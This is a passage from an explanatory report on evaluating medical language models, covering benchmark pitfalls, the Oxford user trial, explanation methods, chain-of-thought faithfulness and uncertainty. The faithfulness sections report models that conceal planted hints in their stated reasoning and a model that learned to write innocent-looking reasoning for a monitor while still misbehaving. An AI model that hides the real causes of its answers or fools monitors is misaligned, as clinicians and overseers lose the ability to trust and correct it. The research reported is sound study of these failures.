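A confidence interval accounts only for the luck of which questions came up. It doesn't help if the questions concern the wrong patients, or if the average conceals a group for whom the model does badly. Imagine a model that is right for 95% of patients overall but only 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of them:

$$
0.1\times 0.70 + 0.9\times 0.978 \approx 0.95.
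$$

Among 1,000 patients, the model makes 30 mistakes in one group of 100 and 20 among the other 900. That group is a tenth of the patients but accounts for 60% of the mistakes, which the overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show.

A disaggregated evaluation would expose the problem, but it needs many questions. If only 50 of 500 questions concern the smaller group, the interval around its 70% runs from about 57% to 83%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 320 questions on that group alone. Researchers can also keep the symptoms fixed and change only the patient. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) did this with a description of two weeks of headache, blurred vision and nausea, which three models each assessed 210 times across seven demographic conditions. The models' diagnoses and urgency assessments varied with the patient's gender. Because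 the experiment used only one set of symptoms, it can't establish how common such differences are.

An average score also gives harmless and lethal errors equal weight unless the scoring separates them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 clinical cases that measures how often a model's advice could cause severe harm. The rate was 8.9% for the best model and 24.5% for the worst. For tools that summarise records, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025) proposes classifying each error by type and potential harm.

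Two models that both score 90% can differ in consistency. One might have a 90% chance of getting any question right each time, while the other always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest. If a doctor asks each model the same question five times, the first will be right every time in only 59% of cases, compared with 90% for the second. The second is also easier to work with, because doctors can learn which questions not to ask it. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance, and that handling of emergencies was among the unreliable areas.

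### Leaked questions, wording and graders

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. If a model would get 75% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 80%. Published questions are hard to keep out of training data, and ISED warns that developers can also use them to generate similar practice questions. Evaluators can plant a distinctive string of text in the test files and later check whether a model has learned it, but according to ISED, only withholding a large part of the test will reduce the risk substantially. Fourteen of the MedHELM benchmarks are private, partly to limit contamination and partly to protect patients.

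The wording of a question can matter too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models on how urgently a patient needed care. A physician directed the writing of 17 scenarios, some in a structured clinical format and some written like a patient's message. The paper concludes that format affects how often models appear to underestimate an emergency. But the formats didn't always contain the same facts. In a case about a missed insulin dose, the structured version had a full set of laboratory results, while the patient's version had only a home meter reading. Some of the difference may therefore come from missing information. Information is also missing when real patients ask for help.

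Model graders have biases. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for answers from the grader's own model family and for whichever of two answers comes first. It cites research that put the effect of order at 5 to 15 percentage points. Anthropic had one Claude model grade another on HealthBench, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade its own models on HealthBench Professional, so preference for the grader's own model family is a concern in both cases.

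MedHELM reduces the risk by using a jury of three models from different companies. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury's ratings of 56 answers with clinicians' ratings. Agreement between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and agreement among the clinicians was 0.43. The jury's uncertainty range was 0.10 to 0.69, so this is a weak basis for replacing clinicians. On clinical notes alone, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.31, lower than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.46) and lower than that of a crude count of overlapping words.

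The low agreement among clinicians shows that human graders aren't a perfect standard either. When two people rated chatbot conversations for *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), one treated a missing reply as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

### The Oxford trial

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would test only the model, not how people use it. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute suspected that clean medical questions were a poor guide to what happens when people use these models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that he and his colleagues ran.

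Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They agreed unanimously on the right level of care for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

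| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people who used these models did far worse than the models did alone. In all three groups of model users, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The people without a model chose the right level of care about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. At those odds, if a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the people without a model would have done so.

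Much of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out important information. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were right, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models could also be erratic. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

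None of the usual tests predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on them while its users scored under 20% in the trial. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

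The gap between models and users may be partly an effect of the trial's scoring, since one match was enough, which favored longer lists, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring doesn't explain why users did worse than the people without a model, who filled in the same form. The participants were paid volunteers reading about imaginary symptoms, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on benchmarks but think it unclear whether their users will benefit. Nobody recorded what the model users would have answered without help, so the trial can't show how often a model changed someone's mind, for better or worse.

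Syfrah lists a registered trial that would fill that last gap. It compares people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and participants in both groups make a first guess before getting help. Neither this trial nor any close replication of the Oxford trial with current models has published results so far.

People with medical training may fare better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on difficult cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Students probably know better than the public which details matter and which suggestions are plausible. They also had more to gain, since there was one case that nobody without a model solved.

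### Developers' tests and outside tests

Developers can test a model before anyone else has access to it, and they know how to get the best results from it. They also profit from a high score. Outside evaluators have less reason to overstate the model's performance, but their results are often hard to reconcile with the developer's.

Researchers at the hospital group NYU Langone ran HealthBench on several systems. GPT scored 88.0, Gemini 79.3 and Claude (Opus 4.6) 77.0, while two specialist products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 62.6 and 61.3, according to Darwin Research. Anthropic reports a lower score, 66.7, for the much newer Fable 5.1, but the gap is more likely to come from differences in the tests' questions, grader or scoring than from a decline in Claude.

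The study was independent of the developers, but its benchmark, HealthBench, was created by OpenAI, as EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* points out. GPT came first or tied for first in all seven HealthBench categories, but in another part of the study, which scored answers from 1 to 4, the three general-purpose models did not differ significantly.

Outside evaluators can also underestimate a model. A study at Mass General Brigham, another hospital group, found that models failed to produce a good differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms) 80% to 100% of the time. The newsletter AI-Rx contrasts this with OpenAI's announcement that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by physicians, and suggests that OpenAI mostly measured good communication. But accuracy was one of OpenAI's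 five criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the hospital's researchers had switched off web search and the models' reasoning. Doctors who use these models with both features on can't assume that either result applies to them.

Studies with real patients would be more informative, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes an exception. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations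 that need to be stopped could be as high as about 3%.

### What a usable result should state

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for research papers on language models in medicine. Among other things, it requires researchers to name the task and the patients it concerns, describe the data, explain why their measure matters for the clinical task, and report results on measures they chose in advance. Choosing in advance prevents them from trying ten measures and publishing only the most flattering result. ISED's advice overlaps with the checklist but covers AI evaluations in general. ISED advises evaluators to give a confidence interval for almost every result and to disclose any conflicts of interest. If a report on the imaginary dosing tool followed both, it might contain these entries.

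| What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help the hospital decide whether doctors may use the tool for adult blood thinner doses |
| System | Version 3.1 with the hospital's own guideline library, instructions and filter |
| Questions and answers | 500 unpublished questions based on local records; two pharmacists agreed on each answer |
| Grading | A language model graded all 500 answers; a pharmacist rechecked 100 and disagreed with 3 grades |
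| Overall result | 460 of 500 correct: 92% (95% interval 90% to 94%) |
| Result by group | Kidney disease: 35 of 50 correct, 70% (57% to 83%) |
| Comparison | Junior doctors without the tool answered the same questions |
| Limits | No children; no test of whether doctors notice wrong doses |
| Conflicts of interest | The software supplier paid for the pharmacists' time |

Researchers can't always follow such advice. The TRIPOD-LLM checklist in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) lists the training data and last training dates of the companies' models as unavailable. Without this information, an outsider can do little to rule out contamination except write new questions, as this study's researchers did.

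ISED also advises evaluators to withhold some information, including methods for defeating a model's safeguards and part of the test set. Secret questions protect the test from contamination but make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in it. As a partial solution, MedHELM lets anyone submit a model, and its researchers run the model on the private benchmarks in a secure environment and publish the scores.

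## What kinds of explanation can a language model give, and are they faithful?

Test results describe a model's performance over hundreds of questions, but a doctor reading a single answer may also want to know why the model gave it. One patient can illustrate the main kinds of explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a 32-year-old woman to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. She was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. One of the model's two most likely answers was visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

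| Kind of explanation | What it could look like for this patient |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Pregnancy contributed 48 points and high blood pressure 32 |
| Counterfactual | If her blood pressure had been 118/74, the model would have suggested asking about her appetite |
| Similar cases | Three earlier patients with the same symptoms, two of whom had pre-eclampsia |
| Chain of thought | Before the answer: she is pregnant with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, so pre-eclampsia is likely, so look for signs that it is severe |
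| Justification written afterwards | After the answer: visual disturbances are a red flag for severe pre-eclampsia |
| Cited source | A link to the list of warning signs in a pregnancy guideline |
| Internal analysis | A diagram of activity inside the model that leads from pregnancy to pre-eclampsia to visual problems |

The model really did write a justification like this one, and Lindsey and colleagues produced such a diagram. The other entries are invented.

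Liao and Vaughan think a good explanation should at least be faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person receiving it and useful for their purpose. These aims can conflict. The diagram probably comes closest to how the model works, but few doctors could interpret it.

### Attribution, counterfactuals and similar cases

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Many methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. The Shapley value of a detail $i$ is

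$$
\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].
$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ details about the patient, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output, in this case the probability it gives to pre-eclampsia, when it receives only the details in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in that probability when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is the average change over every order in which the details could be added.

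Suppose researchers consider just two details and get these invented results.

| Details the model receives | Probability of pre-eclampsia |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| High blood pressure only | 4% |
| Pregnancy only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

Each detail can arrive first or second, so its Shapley value is the average of two changes:

$$
\phi_{\text{pregnancy}}=\tfrac12(20-0)+\tfrac12(80-4)=48,
\qquad
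\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(80-20)=32.
$$

The two values add up to 80 points, the whole rise from 0% to 80%. But pregnancy alone adds only 20 points and high blood pressure alone only 4, so most of the rise comes from the combination. A doctor would most want to know this, but two separate scores don't show it.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of details. Two details have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so popular tools such as SHAP estimate the values instead. Removing a detail from a text can also change what the text implies. If a note no longer mentions a pregnancy, the model may treat the woman as not pregnant, rather than treating her pregnancy status as unknown. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, argue that attribution methods fail on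 language models because the models are so complex and can respond differently to the same input. Liao and Vaughan think that attribution could be adequate when a model only sorts texts into categories, but that answering questions probably requires a richer explanation.

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Anyone who can use the model can check it by making the change and asking again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system of AI agents that does this on a large scale. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model misdescribed the numbers that a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. A hospital could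 test the pre-eclampsia answer in the same way, by lowering the woman's blood pressure to 118/74 and asking 30 times. It should change nothing else in the input, because otherwise it won't know which change affected the answer.

Explanations by example let a doctor compare her patient with others. The examples might be typical cases of a disease, cases that would lead the model to the same answer, or the training examples that most influenced the model. Outsiders can't identify the influential training examples for most commercial models, because companies keep the training data secret. A hospital could instead search its own records for similar patients. Those records may help the doctor understand her patient, but they don't explain the model's answer if the model never received them.

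### Reasoning and justifications

A chain of thought, which a language model writes before its answer, can look the same as a justification written afterwards. Only the chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model produces each word from the text so far.

Liao and Vaughan reproduce an example in which GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with the masculine word for doctor. When the user asked why, GPT-4 replied that the English sentence gave no gender and that the masculine form was usually the default, but it listed teachers among the professions for which the default is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" with the masculine word and again explained that the sentence gave no gender. Most readers would accept either explanation on its own, but the two contradict each other about the default for teachers.

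*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

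Mesinovic and colleagues are hopeful about techniques that arrange a model's reasoning as a tree or a graph, so that a reader can see several lines of thought and how they connect. These diagrams may well make the reasoning easier to follow, but the model still writes the text in them, which can be as misleading as an explanation in a paragraph.

### How a model comes to cite a source

A language model without a search tool can produce references only from memory, and it may invent them. Retrieval-augmented generation gives it real documents to cite. A typical system works as follows.

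1. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the hospital's guidelines into short passages. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
2. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. The software gives each of these passages a label and sends them to the model along with the question and an instruction to use them.
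4. The model writes an answer and puts the labels next to the statements that the passages are supposed to support.
5. The application turns the labels into links that the doctor can open.

Any of these steps can go wrong. For the pregnant woman, the search might return a guideline on high blood pressure in other adults, which recommends drugs that can harm a fetus. The model might misread the right passage, or write a sentence from memory and attach the label of a passage on the same subject. Liao and Vaughan cite research in which AI search engines often made unsupported statements and gave inaccurate citations. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that systems with retrieval still hallucinate.

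Researchers can test whether a cited passage influenced a model's answer by removing the passage and asking the question again. A doctor may not need to know this, since she can open the cited guideline and check whether it supports the advice.

### Checking an answer one fact at a time

From a link at the end of a paragraph, a doctor can't tell which of the paragraph's statements the source supports. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system that splits an answer into "atomic facts", each a single claim that is either right or wrong. The system checks each claim separately against a collection of medical guidelines, corrects the ones that fail, and links every claim to the most relevant passages. This invented example applies the idea to an answer about the pregnant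 woman.

| Claim in the draft answer | What the guideline contains | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia can develop after 20 weeks of pregnancy | The same statement | It stays |
| Visual disturbances are a sign of severe disease | The same statement | It stays |
| Ramipril is a good first drug for her blood pressure | A warning against ramipril in pregnancy and a recommendation of labetalol | The system replaces ramipril with labetalol |
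| The pain usually passes within a day | Nothing on this | The system marks it as unsupported |

The third claim is the dangerous one, and a reader could easily miss it in a fluent paragraph where everything else is true. Splitting the answer into separate claims forces the system to check that claim against the guideline separately from the others.

Vladika and colleagues report that their system improved answers by up to 40% overall and detected 50% of hallucinations. That is useful, but a doctor still can't assume that the remaining claims are safe. The method also isn't designed to notice what an answer leaves out. Every claim about the pregnant woman could be true in an answer that never mentions that she needs urgent care. Researchers have run trials to test whether such checks raise clinicians' trust.

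Atomic fact-checking gives the doctor reasons to believe or doubt an answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. She would need a faithful explanation to learn that.

### What makes an explanation faithful

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate. It needn't mention every calculation inside the model. They list four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful.

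- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If a researcher changes "her liver tests are abnormal" to "her liver tests are normal" in the reasoning and the model still reaches the same conclusion, that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion has to depend on the reasoning, not on something else that the reasoning covers up.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning has to include every critical cause.
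- **Soundness.** The reasoning should meet the proper standards for the subject, such as logic or medical practice.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. A model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately, and that report would be useful to a hospital looking for faults.

To see why the other conditions matter, suppose the woman's family doctor has sent a referral letter that ends "probably gallstones". The model recommends a scan of her gallbladder. Its explanation lists the pain on her upper right side, the nausea and the abnormal liver tests, all of which can occur with gallstones, but doesn't mention the letter. If the model would have suspected pre-eclampsia without the letter, the explanation is unfaithful even though every statement in it is true. The hospital doctor then believes that two independent opinions agree,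 when the model has only repeated the family doctor's opinion.

Medical researchers often assume that a chain of thought is faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 217 of them (22%), a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting what the model had actually computed. The proportion was higher among the medical papers, at 14 of 35 (40%), though that is a small sample.

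### Planting a hint

Nobody can read a model's true reasons from its output, so researchers supply a possible reason and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would include the hint as a reason. For example, if a hint changes the answers to 80 of 200 questions and appears in the reasoning for 20 of those 80, the model's score is 25%. The other 120 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

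Miles Turpin and colleagues published an influential early test of faithfulness in 2023, which Barez and colleagues summarise. Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models often picked the same position on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They produced detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

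Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When Anthropic tested two of them in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful chains of thought in Anthropic's test were longer than the faithful ones.

Still, training for reasoning seems to help. In another test that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without that training. The kind of hint also matters. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

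Young's own study, from March 2026, is much larger, covering 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint played on the models' tendency to agree with the user, they acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. That is worrying for medicine, because doctors often mention the first opinion when they ask for a second.

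The scores also depend on the method used to classify the cases. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two models in different studies could therefore come from the classification method alone.

Young also compared models' answers with the reasoning they write beforehand. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Another possibility is that answers are much shorter and leave most things out. In either case, a doctor who sees only the answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

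### Hints and edits in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. Some prompts ended with a blunt hint that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
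| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other two models but followed it no less often. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that companies train these models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they comply with such an explicit hint. A remark in a referral letter would be subtler and might have a smaller effect. Turpin's trick of putting the correct answer in the same position in every example barely worked on these models. When that position was B and the correct answer to the new question was elsewhere, they chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

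In another experiment, each model had to list its reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. Afolabi and colleagues then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that many of the steps played no part in reaching it. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who recognised pre-eclampsia from five clues would probably still recognise it from four, even if she had honestly reported using all five.

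The removals lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so overall they did slightly more harm than good. Afolabi and colleagues say that removals helped more often than they harmed, but they are comparing the rate at which removals corrected wrong answers with the rate at which they made right answers wrong, and the models had few wrong answers to correct. The experiment is still valuable because there are few like it. The survey *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning, and this experiment as the closest thing to a solution so far.

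In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in the questions. They asked Llama 3.1 which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, but the model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

They made similar edits to severity, negations, age and sex in questions from four medical benchmarks. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Damaging the written reasoning also left accuracy roughly unchanged, and the models were just as accurate when they answered without writing any reasoning. These results suggest that the models' answers depended little on the reasoning they wrote.

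The 72.9% probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. If a patient's age makes no difference to the diagnosis, a good explanation may not mention it. The figure also comes from 11 models that anyone can download, most of them small and some old. Xu and colleagues tested three commercial models too, but couldn't obtain their reasoning texts. A hospital that buys a commercial model may face the same obstacle.

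A model's written reasoning seems to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that suggest this, and another that found models continuing to write out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A model can probably recall the drug for mountain sickness without any reasoning. If it has to estimate a patient's kidney function from her age, weight and blood test and then adjust a dose, it is more likely to depend on the intermediate results it writes down. Barez and colleagues want researchers to work out which tasks require written reasoning, which nobody has done thoroughly for medicine.

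A good score on a hint test shows that a model mentions planted hints, but the model could still omit other influences on its answer, such as the patient's sex or the order of the notes. Some researchers think the tests exaggerate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues mention that criticism but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

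An explanation may be useful even if it isn't faithful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the correct diagnosis by copying the answer to a similar case in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. The explanation misrepresents what the model did, but a doctor can check it against the patient and the textbook. If she finds that her pregnant patient has high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and that these indicate pre-eclampsia, she has good reason to accept the diagnosis however the model reached it.

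This argument is strong when the doctor has the time and knowledge to check the explanation, and when the explanation contains everything that matters. In the gallstones example, the explanation gives the facts that favour gallstones but omits the pregnancy and the blood pressure, so the doctor could confirm every statement in it and still reach the wrong conclusion. To notice the omission, she would have to ask what else could cause these symptoms, and an explanation that sounds complete gives her less reason to ask.

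Many readers don't check explanations at all. Liao and Vaughan cite experiments in which explanations influenced people even when their content was meaningless. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether explanations help them reject wrong advice.

An unfaithful explanation also makes it harder for a hospital to predict whether the model will repeat its mistakes, because the hospital needs to know their real cause. If the referral letters led the model to suggest gallstones but staff believe the pain did, they may add a warning about abdominal pain to its instructions instead of removing the letters. Liao and Vaughan suggest that someone debugging or adapting a model may need more faithful explanations than someone using it for a low-stakes task.

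People also give reasons that differ from what moved them, but Barez and colleagues argue that it is still fair to demand more of a model. In critical fields, they point out, other people can check a person's stated reasons against documents and other evidence. Training can also teach a model to hide its objectives, and researchers are free to inspect a model's internals, unlike a colleague's brain.

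Training can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write innocent reasoning while it continued to misbehave. Similarly, if a company rewards explanations because doctors like them, the explanations could become more persuasive without becoming more faithful.

### Looking inside the model

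Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own words. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the case of the pregnant woman. They considered individual artificial neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a second model to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They inferred what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, then traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

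The description of the woman did not contain the word "pre-eclampsia", but it activated features for the condition. Her pregnancy contributed most to this, followed by her blood pressure and then her other symptoms. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

This was only a hypothesis, because the second model is an imperfect copy. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself. Claude's most likely suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders. This is better evidence than any explanation in the model's own words, because the researchers suppressed the supposed cause and the answer changed as they had predicted.

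The case was easy, with textbook symptoms and one clear diagnosis. In a harder case, a 45-year-old man had developed fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the suggestion came from comparing heart failure with a blocked artery or only from an association with alarming symptoms. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small part of what happens inside the model. They warn against treating such results as a reason to trust medical answers without a human expert.

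Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues tested two tools that do this directly and a third that also reads a model's activity. An AI agent had to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with only the text of the conversation. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly described a causal connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

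The result from Karvonen and colleagues is discouraging for anyone who hopes to read an explanation of an ordinary answer straight from a model's activity, but it doesn't count against internal analysis in general. The same kinds of tools have done well when researchers deliberately trained a strange behavior into a model and then looked for it. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that intervene on the model, such as suppressing the pre-eclampsia features, because these come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict.

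Internal analysis is hard to use on the ward, partly because it requires access to the model's weights, which most companies don't give to hospitals. According to Barez and colleagues, current tools often need a lot of computing power, don't scale to the most advanced models and produce results that even experts find hard to interpret. They also usually work after the event, while a doctor with a pregnant patient in severe pain needs an explanation within minutes. For now, developers and researchers can use these tools much more easily than clinicians can.

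A hospital can run a hint test without access to the model's internals. It could write notes for 100 fictional patients, add "probably gallstones" to their referral letters, and count how many answers change and how many of the explanations mention the letter. Karvonen and colleagues say each of their automated investigations, which includes 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2.

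## How is a language model's uncertainty measured and expressed?

A doctor who can't find out why a model gave an answer may still be able to learn how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and a model suggests pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The doctor might start treatment before a scan if the suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, but if the chance is 20%, she will want to look into other causes as well.

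Language models calculate the probabilities of words, but these probabilities are hard to convert into the probability that an answer is true.

### From words to answers

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. For this patient it might give 40% to "pulmonary", 25% to "PE" (the usual abbreviation) and 10% to "blood", as in "blood clot in the lung". All three lead to the same diagnosis, so the 40% understates the model's support for it. Once the model has written "pulmonary", it might give "embolism" 95%, but this overstates its support for the diagnosis, because the number is high mostly because few other words fit there. A false statement can also get a high probability if it is common in the training data.

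For a whole answer, a common summary is the average of the logarithms of the word probabilities, which Lucas and colleagues write as

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i}).
$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of the answer's $n$ words or fragments, and $p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$ is its probability given everything before it. The average can obscure a low probability for the word that matters most. Suppose a model writes a 20-word sentence recommending a dose, and assigns a probability of 99% to each of 19 words but only 40% to the number. The average, converted back into a probability, is about 95%.

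A model that estimates well whether its answer is right may still estimate poorly whether a patient has a disease. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. To estimate the probability that each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure, they used either the probability of the word fragment that stood for "yes" or a percentage that the model wrote when asked.

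Neither method was better than chance at ranking patients with a disease above patients without it. The "yes" probabilities all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. A conventional machine-learning program trained on the same records did better. A similar program trained on the language models' internal activity did almost as well for sepsis, so the models contained useful information that their probabilities didn't reflect. Both language models are old, and newer ones may do better.

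### Asking the model, and asking it again

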